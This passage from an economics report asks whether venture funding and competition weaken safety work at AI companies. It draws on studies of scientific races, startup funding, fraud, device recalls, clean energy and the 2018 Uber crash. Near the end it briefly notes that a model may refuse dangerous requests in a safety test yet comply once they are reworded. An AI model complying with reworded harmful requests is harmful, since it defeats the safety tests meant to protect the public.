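| Effect of more competitors | Less safety and more risk | Less safety work by each buyer, but often more by the provider |

Both models could describe the same company. Customers may press a laboratory to stop its AI from giving bad legal advice, while competition with other laboratories may lead it to shorten tests for catastrophic misuse. Tsoy's model excludes catastrophes, so it offers little evidence about how competition affects them.

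Some evidence suggests that customers care about safety. In a 2024 survey by the venture firm Menlo Ventures, quoted by Willison (2024), 46 percent of organisations named security and safety as a reason for moving to a new language model. Slightly fewer named price (44 percent) or performance (42 percent). But the organisations that named "security and safety" may have been thinking mainly of their own data rather than of harm to others.

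### What races do to quality

Safety spending is hard to observe, so the best measurements of racing come from other fields. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), the economists Hill and Stein studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Teams deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records how well each proposed shape fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein could therefore measure the quality of the work separately from its importance.

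They predicted how often other researchers would cite each of 20,434 newly solved protein structures, using only facts that scientists knew in advance, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers had already discussed it. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with projects at the 10th.

Around 6 percent of the unpromising projects ended up in a race, and the rate for the promising ones was about 3.8 percentage points higher. Scientists finished the promising projects about two and a half months faster, on work that otherwise took about 1.8 years. The quality of that work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, a large difference. The most promising projects also had slightly more people working on them, so a lack of staff is unlikely to explain the lower quality.

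The difficulty of working with important proteins seems to explain little of the quality gap. When Hill and Stein adjusted for the size and complexity of each structure, the gap shrank by only about 10 percent. They also compared ordinary laboratories with publicly funded groups whose job was to map a wide variety of proteins. These groups cared less about publishing first, and the quality of their work fell less as a protein's importance rose. In a survey experiment, the economists randomly varied how much competition scientists thought a project faced. Those who expected more competition worked faster and ran fewer quality checks.

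Later teams repaired most of the damage, but repeating a typical structure costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion improving rushed structures since 1971, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion under a wider range of cost assumptions.

Most of these scientists had no venture investors, so a race can lower quality even without venture capital. Venture capital would lower it further if it increased the reward for winning or funded more competitors. However, the study measured accuracy rather than safety, and other scientists can redo a poor protein structure, while people may not get a second attempt after a serious AI accident.

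Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish their own, so their race was not winner-take-all. They were nearly 20 percent less likely to get into a top journal, according to a summary by iSchools. The summary also reports that 877 structural biologists overestimated both how likely they were to lose and how much losing would hurt them. People may rush because they expect a bigger prize than the real one, which is why investors' beliefs about the future market matter in AI.

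A laboratory experiment offers weaker evidence about AI in particular. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers in a game about developing AI. In each round, a player could take a safe step or an unsafe one that moved 1.5 times as far and had a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe steps raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

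The main prediction failed, since players took about as many unsafe steps at a maximum risk of 90 percent as at 60 percent. In further analysis, players were more likely to choose an unsafe step after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also seemed to take more risks, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Everyone in the experiment had a competitor, so it can't show how people would behave without one. The risk also fell on the players rather than on outsiders.

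### Is AI a winner-take-all market?

A few companies have large shares of the market for AI models in 2026. Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, estimated that Anthropic had 40 percent of business spending at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers*.

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) surveyed technology chiefs at 100 very large companies and got a different ranking. It found that OpenAI received 56 percent of the companies' spending on models, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. The survey left out AI coding startups, which may partly explain the difference. Both estimates come from venture firms that are not entirely disinterested.

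No company has the whole market in any of the surveys, and a lead can disappear quickly. Menlo's figures, reported in heise online's *Changing of the guard*, show OpenAI's share of business use falling from 50 to 25 percent in the two years to mid-2025, when Anthropic led with 32 percent. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, *e* is well below 1, since the second and third companies get a substantial share.

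Rivals also copy quickly. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put some pressure on the leaders. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them was about three months behind the best closed model on public sale. The price of a given level of performance has also fallen by a factor of about 13 a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026). A company that gets ahead therefore has little time to charge high prices.

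Still, customers pay much more for some models than for others. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) lists July prices from $4.25 to $50 per million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model produces). The expensive models can be worth it, because an AI agent that fails and tries again uses more tokens with each attempt. PitchBook calls the upper end of the range a "reliability premium". But the most expensive models are also among the most capable, so the prices don't show how much customers pay for reliability and how much for capability.

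Customers can change models, but a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* argues that switching costs are rising, which helps whichever supplier signs up a business first. It also reports that 44 percent of the companies surveyed used Anthropic's models, often alongside OpenAI's. A business that already uses two suppliers can move work between them fairly easily.

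So the current market is not winner-take-all, but it may still reward companies for rushing releases. Three quarters of Anthropic's customers in the a16z survey were using one of two recent models, Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5. If customers move to the best new model every few months, a company that delays a release risks losing them, though it could probably win them back with its next model. A quickly changing market can therefore produce repeated races, each with less at stake than a single race for the whole market.

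Some investors may be betting on a future market that differs from today's. RAND describes two views of what could happen if one developer reached AGI first. Rivals might catch up by investing and copying, as they have with earlier technologies, or the leader might use its AI to stay ahead permanently. We can't tell from today's market shares which view is right. An investor who gives a permanent lead even a modest probability has a reason to fund faster development now, because the payoff would be so large.

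### Paying to capture a market

Venture investors can also try to create a winner-take-all market by covering a startup's losses. In *Venture Predation*, Wansley and Weinstein (2023) describe startups that use investors' money to sell below cost, drive out competitors and then raise prices. Lawyers call this predatory pricing, and the US Supreme Court has described it as "rarely tried" and "rarely successful". The company may never recover its losses, because new competitors can enter the market once it raises prices.

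The law professors answer that venture investors can profit even if the company never recovers its losses from below-cost sales, as long as they can sell their shares to later investors who expect it to. Suppose investors spend $1 billion on below-cost sales for a 5 percent chance of creating a monopoly worth $10 billion, and the company is otherwise worthless. The company is worth $500 million on average, so the plan loses money. But if later investors believe the chance is 25 percent, they will pay $2.5 billion for the company, and the early investors will make a profit of $1.5 billion.

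Uber, for example, told investors before its stock-market listing, while it was still losing money, to expect profit margins of 25 percent once "competitive pressures" eased, according to City AM's *Keeping loss-making giants like WeWork flush with VC cash is killing competition*. The strategy can do damage even if the company never gains a monopoly. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Venture Predation* (2023), the professors' summary of their article, points to drivers who took out car loans because Uber's subsidies made their earnings look more sustainable than they were. It also argues that the money could have paid for more useful innovation.

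The theory has some weak points. It assumes that later investors will overestimate the chance of a monopoly, but they have a strong incentive to check. Customers also benefit from low prices while they last. And many honest startups lose money at first because their costs fall as they grow, so courts can't easily tell predation from ordinary competition.

AI looks like a difficult market to capture by selling at a loss. Google can cover losses for years with money from its other businesses, and a company that drove out its rivals with closed models would still face open-weight models. Falling prices are not evidence of predatory pricing, because the cost of running a model has been falling too. But early investors could still profit by selling their shares to later investors who overpay for a company with little chance of becoming a monopoly.

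Subsidised prices affect safety indirectly. They bring a new system to more people sooner, perhaps before the company understands how it fails. Discounts also use money that could fund testing, though the company might well have spent it on a larger model instead.

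## Does venture backing change what young companies build?

Economists have spent decades comparing how much venture-backed and other companies invent, how soon they launch products and how often they fail. Few have measured how often the products harm people, so most of the evidence is about speed and bears on safety only indirectly.

### The selection problem

Investors choose which companies to back, so venture-backed companies differ from others before they receive any money. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 startups have a nearly finished product, and that half of these will launch within a year, compared with a tenth of the other 900. Investors can recognise a nearly finished product, so they back 80 companies from the first group and 20 from the second. Even if the money makes no difference, 42 percent of the backed companies will launch within a year, compared with 11 percent of the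 rest.

This problem remains even though Kerr and colleagues found that investors' early scores barely predicted returns. The scores covered only companies that the firm had already decided to fund, so investors may be bad at ranking those companies and still good at turning away hopeless ones.

To separate the effect of venture money from the effect of investors' choice of which companies to back, researchers need a change in funding that is unrelated to how promising the companies are.

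### More patents

Kortum and Lerner (2000), in *Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation*, used a change in US pension rules to study whether venture funding leads to more inventions. In 1979 the Labor Department freed pension funds to make large venture investments, and venture funding rose sharply. Regulators presumably weren't responding to a wave of new inventions, so any increase in inventions afterwards is more likely to have been caused by the funding.

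The economists Kortum and Lerner compared venture funding with patents in 20 US industries over three decades. Industries produced significantly more patents when venture activity rose. From 1983 to 1992, venture capital averaged less than 3 percent of what companies spent on research and development, but they estimate it may have accounted for 8 percent of industrial innovations. On those figures, a dollar of venture capital produced about three times as many patented inventions as a dollar of ordinary corporate research.

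The estimate is sensitive to the method. An earlier version of the study, which NBER's *Venture Capital Spurs Innovation* summarises, put the share at 15 percent instead of 8, which would make a venture dollar nearly six times as productive.

Patents are also an imperfect measure of invention, because a startup might file more of them to impress investors. Kortum and Lerner therefore looked at 530 firms in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, some with venture money and some without. According to NBER, the venture-backed firms did better on other signs of innovation, such as how often later patents cited theirs, so they were probably not just filing more patents.

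But more patents did not clearly make industries more efficient. Hirukawa and Ueda, in *Venture Capital and Industrial Innovation*, repeated the analysis with later data and found that the effect on patents grew stronger in the late 1990s. They found no effect on total factor productivity, the part of an industry's output that the amount of labour and equipment doesn't explain.

Venture money probably increases the amount of invention. Patent counts show little about which kinds of invention it encourages, because a patent for a more powerful battery counts the same as a patent for a safer one.

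### Faster launches

*The Interaction between Product Market and Financing Strategy* (Hellmann and Puri, 2000) is the early study closest to the claim that venture capital makes companies hurry. Hellmann and Puri hand-collected data on high-tech startups in Silicon Valley and divided them into innovators, which were trying to create something new, and imitators. Innovators were more likely to get venture capital. Startups with venture investors also brought their products to market significantly faster, and the difference was greatest among the innovators.

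Hellmann and Puri describe this as an association, and selection could explain some of it, since investors may prefer companies that are about to launch, as in the example of the 1,000 startups. Venture investors could also speed up a launch without anyone cutting corners, for instance by paying for more engineers. To tell whether companies launched faster by cutting corners, researchers would need to know how good the products were, but startups have no equivalent of the public archive that let Hill and Stein measure the quality of protein structures.

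*The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, by Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, deals with selection much better. It uses new airline routes to study what happens when investors pay more attention to companies they already partly own.

Suppose a Boston fund has invested in a Denver startup and its partners have to change planes to visit. An airline then opens a direct flight. The fund chose the startup before the flight existed, so the new route can't have affected the choice. A boom in Denver might explain both the new flight and the startup's success, but a boom would help all Denver startups. The flight makes visits easier only for Boston investors. Comparing the startup with others in its region therefore helps to separate the effect of the investor's involvement from that of the local economy.

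The data covered nearly 23,000 startups and more than 3,000 venture firms over 30 years, according to MIT News. After a direct flight route opened between investors and their companies, the companies produced 3 percent more patents, and each patent received 6 percent more citations. According to Smith School of Business' *Do Venture Capitalists Earn Their Keep?*, the probability of a stock-market listing rose by 1 percent. Almost 90 percent of the venture investors the economists surveyed said direct flights led them to interact more with their companies and helped them understand what the companies were doing.

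These effects are small, but they come from a small change in travel, from two flights to one, for investors who were already involved. The study therefore can't show how a company would have developed with no venture investor.

Patents and listings are also results that investors want. The study is good evidence that investors influence the companies they visit. That makes it more plausible that they influence launch dates and testing too, but the study can't show in which direction. A partner who visits every month might notice that the engineers have skipped their security checks, or might ask why the product isn't out yet.

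### Startups that grow too early

A company can also hurry by hiring salespeople and managers before it knows whether its product works. In *When do startups scale?*, Lee and Kim (2024) treat this as a choice between two risks: a competitor may copy the startup's idea if it waits, and the startup may commit itself to the wrong plan if it expands early.

Startups don't announce when they begin to expand, so the researchers dated expansion from a startup's first job advertisement for a manager or a salesperson. Their data included 6.3 million advertisements from more than 38,000 US startups founded after 2010, according to the Strategic Management Society (2024).

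Knowledge at Wharton reports that startups were 20 to 40 percent more likely to fail if they began expanding within six to 12 months of their founding. If 30 in 100 startups that expanded later failed, for example, 36 to 42 in 100 that expanded early would. Lee and Kim found no evidence that early expansion made a sale or a stock-market listing more likely.

The early group was also less likely to run A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different customers and compares the results. That suggests these startups skipped some of the work of finding out what customers wanted. A company that skips this work may also fail to check whether its product could hurt people, though A/B tests are not themselves safety tests.

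Lee had a personal reason to study the question, having run a startup whose failure Lee blames on following investors' advice to grow fast with little bureaucracy. The study doesn't test whether investors cause early expansion. It covers startups in general, and they chose when to expand. Founders with weak ideas might expand early because they are short of time, in which case the weak idea would explain both the early expansion and the failure.

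If early expansion does cause failures, venture investors might still want it. In the $100 million example fund, 12 of the 20 companies failed, so a 20 percent increase would mean 2.4 more failures on average. If those companies would otherwise have been modest successes returning $10 million each, the fund would lose $24 million. It would recover almost all of that if early expansion also made its one very large success 10 percent bigger. Lee and Kim's result on exits doesn't rule this out, because a fund's profit depends more on the size of its largest exit than on the number of exits.

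### Ideas that investors can test quickly and cheaply

Venture capital may affect which companies exist even more than how they behave. Lerner and Nanda (2020), in *Venture Capital’s Role in Financing Innovation*, credit venture capital with some of the world's fastest-growing and most influential companies, but argue that it finances only a "very narrow band" of innovation. It suits ideas that can be tested quickly and cheaply. A team with an idea for an app can release a rough version and see within weeks whether people use it, while a team with a new power plant design may need years of work and an expensive trial plant to learn whether it works.

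The price of a test matters because most ideas fail. Suppose one idea in ten is good and an investor has $10 million for tests. If a test costs $1 million, the investor can try ten ideas and has a 65 percent chance of finding at least one good one. If a test costs $10 million, the investor can try one idea and has a 10 percent chance.

How soon a project pays off matters because a fund has to return its investors' money, and they could have earned something elsewhere. If a fund aims to earn 20 percent a year, a project that pays off in eight years has to return about three times as much as one that costs the same and pays off in two.

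Venture funds invest heavily in biotechnology, even though drugs take many years to reach patients. Drug trials come in stages that other investors and large drug companies understand, so a startup with good results from an early trial can raise more money or sell itself long before the drug is approved. Investors need an early result that a buyer will believe, even if the final answer is years away.

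*On the Lifecycle Dynamics of Venture Capital and Non-Venture Capital Financed Firms* supports the view that venture capital is "patient" compared with other funding for young companies. Early on, venture investors care more about a company's potential for large scale than about its profit, and they will accept years of losses if it is growing. This is some help to a startup doing expensive research, but less to one whose careful approach slows its growth.

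### Cancer drugs that take too long to test

The best evidence that private money avoids slow projects comes from medicine. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) studied clinical trials of cancer treatments. Trials of drugs for late-stage cancer are fairly short because researchers soon learn whether patients live longer. Trials of drugs that treat early-stage cancer or prevent cancer take much longer. Using four decades of data, they concluded that private research investment is distorted towards the shorter projects.

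They considered two explanations. One is short-termism, meaning that companies give too little weight to distant profits. The other is the patent system. A patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before starting trials. A drug whose trials take four years would have 16 years of protected sales, while one whose trials take 14 years would have six. Even a perfectly patient company would prefer the drug with the shorter trials.

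The public sector is more willing than the private sector to invest in long-term cancer projects, according to Williams (quoted in Medical Xpress, 2015), so these projects are evidently not scientifically hopeless. This counts against the explanation that companies work on late-stage cancer just because it is easier to study. Williams adds that the companies are not "doing anything wrong", given their incentives.

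The study covers private firms in general and does not compare venture-backed companies with others, so it offers no evidence that venture capital makes the problem worse. A fund's ten-year life might make it worse, but large listed drug companies face the same patent law and also have impatient shareholders.

One remedy the economists considered was to let companies use surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for survival. A trial might measure whether a tumour has shrunk instead of how long the patient lives. This shortens slow projects, so nobody has to become more willing to wait for results.

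### Do venture-backed companies have worse safety records?

The most direct test outside AI would compare recalls, data breaches or injuries at venture-backed companies with those at similar companies without venture backing. Few researchers seem to have done this, even in 2025 and 2026, partly because private companies disclose little and partly because venture-backed companies attract more attention from journalists and regulators, which makes their mistakes more likely to become public.

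The closest recent study, *Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026), examines fraud at 4,094 companies that had just listed on the stock market. This gets around the disclosure problem because newly listed companies all face similar scrutiny, whoever financed them before. The researchers counted shareholder lawsuits that alleged fraud starting within two years of the listing and that courts did not dismiss.

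From 2002 to 2023, 8.6 percent of the venture-backed companies and 3.4 percent of the others faced such a lawsuit. When the researchers compared companies that listed in the same industry and year, and adjusted for size and growth, the difference was 4.4 percentage points, or 54 percent of the average rate.

To deal with selection, Dyck and colleagues used the amount of venture money available in a company's home state around the time it was founded, which should affect whether the company gets venture capital but not whether its founder is honest. The difference remained. But the researchers acknowledge that plentiful money could also make investors less careful, so this method can't show exactly what causes the extra lawsuits. Shareholders also tend to sue after a share price falls, and venture-backed companies may have more volatile share prices even if they are just as honest as other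 companies.

The difference was statistically significant from 2013 to 2023 but not from 2002 to 2012. Carried interest and power-law returns existed in both periods, so they can't explain the change on their own.

The researchers blame weaker oversight. They compiled a second dataset of 614 venture-backed startups that had faced fraud allegations, many of which never went public, and compared them with other startups. Startups whose founders controlled the board were 88 percent more likely to commit fraud than those where investors held or shared control. Each additional investor raised the likelihood by about 8 percent, perhaps because each relied on the others to monitor the company. These are correlations, though the pattern also held for changes within the same company over time. A revised version of the paper covers 654 startups and again finds more fraud charges against venture-backed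 companies after they go public.

Venture-backed companies face more fraud lawsuits, but among them, fraud is less common where investors have more control. This makes it less clear that investors push otherwise careful founders into misconduct, though they may still add pressure in other ways. Fraud was more common at startups with high valuations, which the researchers think is because founders felt they had to meet high expectations. It was also more common where investors were entitled to more than they had put in before founders received anything, which fits Broughman and Wansley's account of how investors' contracts can encourage risk-taking.

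Fraud is also a poor proxy for safety, because it mainly hurts investors. Investors were victims in 89 percent of the startup cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, while the general public was a victim in 6.5 percent. But the public was a victim in 22 percent of the criminal cases brought by the Justice Department.

Some frauds hurt outsiders. Theranos, a blood-testing startup, misled investors about its technology, and patients suffered misdiagnoses and delayed treatment. But reputation doesn't seem to restrain founders much. Dyck and colleagues found that founders accused of fraud later started as many new venture-backed companies as similar founders who hadn't been accused.

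Other research is more favorable to venture-backed companies. In *Does Venture Capital Backing Improve Disclosure Controls and Procedures?*, Cumming, Hass and colleagues (2022) also studied newly listed companies and found that the venture-backed ones reported fewer material weaknesses, which are serious gaps in the checks that keep financial reports accurate. Managers report these gaps themselves, so a company might report fewer because it looked less carefully. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that venture investors neglect all dull, careful work.

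Medical device recalls offer a more direct measure of safety. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) covers all 950 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, some several times. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance. Devices with no reported clinical validation, meaning no test on patients or their data, had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

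Listed companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. After adjusting for validation, medical specialty and clearance date, the researchers found that the odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for listed companies' devices as for those of unlisted companies. They suggest that investors may be pressing listed companies to launch faster.

If that explanation is right, the pressure comes from stock-market investors, and private companies, including venture-backed startups, do better. But the study didn't separate venture-backed companies from other private ones or adjust for how widely hospitals used each device. People have many more chances to notice a fault in a scanner used by 1,000 hospitals than in one used by 10, and listed companies probably sell more scanners.

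*Beneficial, Harmful, or Both?* (Bendig, Hensellek and Schulte, 2023) found that as large US firms invested more in startups, recalls of the firms' own products first rose and then fell. The study did not examine the startups' products.

There is more evidence on private equity funds, which usually buy whole, established companies. When inspectors or hospitals keep good records, researchers can compare safety under different owners, and the results vary. *Private Equity, Consumers, and Competition*, a study of nursing homes, cites earlier work in which private equity ownership improved food safety and workplace safety. The results in healthcare are worse. *Evaluating trends in private equity ownership and impacts*, a systematic review, found mixed to harmful effects on quality and no consistent benefits. Private equity funds, like venture funds, pay their managers with carried interest, so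 that form of pay evidently doesn't lead to the same safety record everywhere. The effects of venture capital on safety could vary just as much.

### Safety work with slow or invisible results

None of these researchers studied safety work at AI companies, so predictions about it are inferences. The most plausible is that venture-backed companies will pay for safety work mainly when its results appear before the next funding round.

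Some safety work would easily pass Lerner and Nanda's test. A company that wants its chatbot to stop revealing customers' personal data can measure the leaks, fix the model and measure again within days, and a customer will understand the result. Capability work passes at least half of the test. Training a large model is expensive, but the company learns within months whether the new model is better.

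Investors have great difficulty judging whether a company's efforts to prevent a rare accident are working. Suppose a company says its precautions have cut the yearly chance of a serious accident from 5 percent to 1 percent, and an investor thinks it equally likely that this is true or that the precautions have had no effect. After two years without an accident, the investor should be only 52 percent confident that the precautions work. After ten years, the planned life of a fund, that rises to only 60 percent. Even an investor who wants the precautions to succeed has no good way to tell whether the company has wasted its money on them.

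Long-term research has a similar problem, because a five-year project to understand why models behave as they do might produce nothing to show at the next two or three funding rounds. The cancer study suggests that other private companies would also hesitate to fund such projects. Staged financing probably makes them even harder for startups, while a company with steady profits can keep paying for slow research if its managers believe in it. As with cancer prevention, governments and charities may have to pay for much of this work.

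The fraud study supports a more hopeful prediction about one kind of harm. Investors with real control over a company may stop its founders from lying about what a product can do, because the investors would be among the victims. The study gives no reason to expect them to be as vigilant when a product works as promised and someone uses it to attack a stranger.

Good surrogate measures could attract private money to some of the neglected work. A laboratory might count how often a model helps with a simulated cyberattack instead of waiting for a real one, which would let a company show progress within weeks. But a model might refuse every dangerous request in the test and still agree to the same requests when they are reworded, just as a drug can shrink a tumour without helping the patient live longer.

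## What happened to careful engineering in earlier investment booms?

Venture funding swings widely from year to year. If abundant funding makes companies less careful, startups that first raised money in a boom should turn out differently from those that did so in a quiet market. Economists have compared the two groups on failures, value and patents, but not on safety. Industry case studies describe the engineering in more detail, but they are weaker evidence about causes.

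### Startups funded in hot and quiet markets

In *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (2013), Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf followed 12,285 US startups that received their first venture money between 1985 and 2004. They called a quarter "active" if investors funded more new startups in it than in the median quarter of the same period.

| | Active quarters | Quiet quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Startups that failed outright | 32% | 18% |
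| Startups that listed on the stock market | 10% | 13% |
| Average value at listing | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents per listed company, filed in the three years after first funding | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent within three years | 8.4 | 5.5 |

Companies funded in booms failed more often, but those that succeeded were worth more. If investors had simply backed worse companies, the successful ones would have been worth less. The economists conclude that investors back riskier and more original companies when money is plentiful.

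Adjusting for the company's industry, the year it listed and the money it had raised makes the difference in value much smaller. Moving from a fairly quiet quarter (the 25th percentile) to a fairly busy one (the 75th) then adds $54 million to the value at listing, while the chance of failure rises from 20 to 35 percent. Around an average value of $311 million, an extra $54 million would not quite make up for the drop from 13 listings per hundred startups to ten. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suspect that only the most experienced investors make money from their riskier bets.

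The economists also compared each investor's own choices in hot and quiet markets. The failure rate was higher in hot markets by almost as much as it was across all investors, so inexperienced newcomers don't explain the extra failures.

Risky new technologies might both attract the money in a boom and cause the failures. To test this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at how much money buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Buyout funds purchase established companies, so their fundraising should have little to do with new inventions. But pension funds and endowments often set one budget for buyout and venture funds together, so venture funds usually raise more when buyout funds do. The pattern was even stronger when the economists used only the variation in venture funding that buyout fundraising predicted. The test would mislead if something else, such as cheap credit, both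 helped buyout funds and made startups riskier two years later.

In a separate theory paper, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf explain why plentiful money might favour original ideas. A startup can do well and still fail because nobody has money for its next round. In the earlier example of a $110 project, the test was worth up to $89 to an investor. If there is a 50 percent chance that no money will be available after a good result, the test is worth only $44.50. A test that costs $60 is then worth running in a hot market but not in a cold one. The investor could avoid this risk by providing the whole $110 at the start, but could then no longer stop after a bad result, and the project would lose money again. *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, by Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, reviews later research on how booms affect which firms get money and on what terms.

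These results suggest that a boom might pay for an unusual AI safety idea that investors would refuse in a quiet year, but it might also pay for more companies with untested products. The economists measured financial risk, and a company can go bankrupt without hurting anyone except its investors and staff. They also did not separate risky ideas from risky management, and founders may run their companies more aggressively when funding is easy to get. There is little sign that the boom companies rushed to the stock market, though, since they took almost as long to get from first funding to a listing as the others did.

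### Clean energy, 2006 to 2011

Venture firms invested more than $25 billion in clean energy startups from 2006 to 2011 and lost over half of it. *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan, 2016) estimated how much investors in each startup's first major funding round got back.

| Type of company | Returned per dollar invested |
|---|---|
| Software | about $3.50 |
| Finance for solar farms and similar projects | 25 cents |
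| Other services, such as energy audits | 20 cents |
| New materials, chemicals and processes | 17 cents |
| New combinations of existing hardware | 5 cents |

The estimates are rough. Companies seldom disclose who owns what, so Gaddy and colleagues assumed that these investors held 12 percent at the exit. They also counted a company as worthless if it had gone three years without an exit or new money. A single success could turn a loss into a gain. Investments in companies funded in 2010 returned 45 percent a year with the thermostat maker Nest included, but lost 23 percent a year without it.

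Investors usually wrote off a company that had not reached an exit within three to five years of a major funding round. In that time, a solar startup with a new material had to perfect the chemistry, build a factory and compete with ordinary silicon panels. Some companies raised hundreds of millions of dollars for factories while still developing the technology. Solyndra, which made cylindrical solar tubes, received $500 million in federal loan guarantees and then went bankrupt. Cheap Chinese panels and falling natural gas prices had made it harder for any US energy startup to compete.

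Gaddy and colleagues think most of these companies would have failed anyway. New energy hardware took too long to develop and cost too much to manufacture. It also competed with cheap fuel and electricity, which left little profit to spend on research. Large energy companies rarely wanted to buy the startups. Lerner and Nanda make a similar argument about which technologies suit venture capital.

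Medical startups did better than clean energy startups, although drugs are also slow and expensive to develop. Gaddy and colleagues attribute this partly to large drug companies buying the startups early. But 6 percent of the medical startups sold on good terms, compared with just under 4 percent of the clean energy ones, which is a small difference to explain such different results.

From 2010 investors cut their funding for new clean energy companies and moved what remained towards software and project finance. Some hardware companies also moved towards software, including the lighting company Bridgelux, which sold its remaining hardware business to concentrate on it. The number of new clean energy startups fell from 75 in 2007 to 24 in 2013. So slow engineering lost its funding, which is different from companies doing it carelessly.

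van den Heuvel and Popp (2022), in *The Role of Venture Capital and Governments in Clean Energy*, put more of the blame on weak demand. They used data on about 149,000 US startups, including later ones that Gaddy and colleagues could not have studied.

High costs were probably not the main problem for clean energy startups. Energy startups that sold mostly software and reached an exit had raised an average of about $50 million after their first major round, compared with $94 million for other clean energy companies. These software-focused startups at first succeeded as often as ordinary software startups, but those funded after 2014 reached exits as rarely as the rest of the clean energy industry. Biotechnology companies needed $80 million on average and continued to do well.

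The economists also looked for signs that good clean energy companies were short of money. If investors had been turning away many promising companies, the few they funded should have been outstanding. Among information technology startups founded from 2010 to 2016, those with venture funding were 36 percentage points more likely to reach an exit than those without it. For clean energy hardware, the difference was only 3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

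Van den Heuvel and Popp used an election to test how demand affects clean energy investment. In January 2010, the Republican Scott Brown unexpectedly won a Senate seat in Massachusetts, which made it very unlikely that Congress would put a price on carbon emissions. Clean energy's share of first major funding rounds fell from 4.9 percent in the nine months before the vote to 3.7 percent in the nine months after. Investors also seem to have become choosier. Clean energy startups funded in the six months before the election were about 40 percentage points less likely to raise another round than those funded just afterwards, after allowing for changes among information technology startups. However, the sample included only 34 clean energy startups, and the estimate fell to 25 points and lost statistical significance with a nine-month window.

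Low profits in energy markets are part of both explanations, but the two lead to different remedies. If the problem is time and cost, slow projects need investors who will wait longer for returns. Such investors will keep companies in business but won't find them customers if the problem is demand.

The demand explanation is more relevant to AI safety. Much of the benefit of clean energy, such as cleaner air and less harm from climate change, goes to people other than the buyer. Safety work that protects outsiders has the same problem. Clean energy investors apparently responded to the prospect of a law that would make buyers pay for the benefit to others, so they were not opposed in principle to funding work that helps outsiders.

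### Self-driving cars

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was then a private company that had raised billions of dollars from venture firms and other investors. Its founder had said the company's survival depended on self-driving cars. Days after the crash, The New York Times reported that the self-driving team aimed to offer a driverless service by the end of the year and wanted to impress Uber's new chief executive on an upcoming visit. This pressure came from Uber's own managers, and it is unclear whether investors had asked for the deadline.

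The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and later as a bicycle, switching back and forth several times. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

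The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the crash. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before emergency braking, because false alarms might make the car brake hard for no reason. After that second, a crash was unavoidable, and the software only began to slow the car gently because it wasn't programmed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. Uber relied on the human operator to take over, but the operator was looking down at a phone.

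Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. In simulations of this braking alone, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

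A few months before the crash, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it put more test cars on the road. It said a new tablet had made the second operator's job simple enough for the driver to do. The self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Managers only occasionally checked videos of the operators, although those checks had already caught 18 people breaking the phone policy.

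The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and said that Uber's "inadequate safety culture" had contributed. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. The agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that Uber "did not make safety the top priority", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). The agency did not mention investors in its list of causes.

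Uber resumed testing nine months later with two people in each car and a top speed of 25 miles an hour. Its engineers had changed their radar's frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system would control the brakes, so the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Uber also created a separate safety department. It could evidently have done much of this before the crash. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020.

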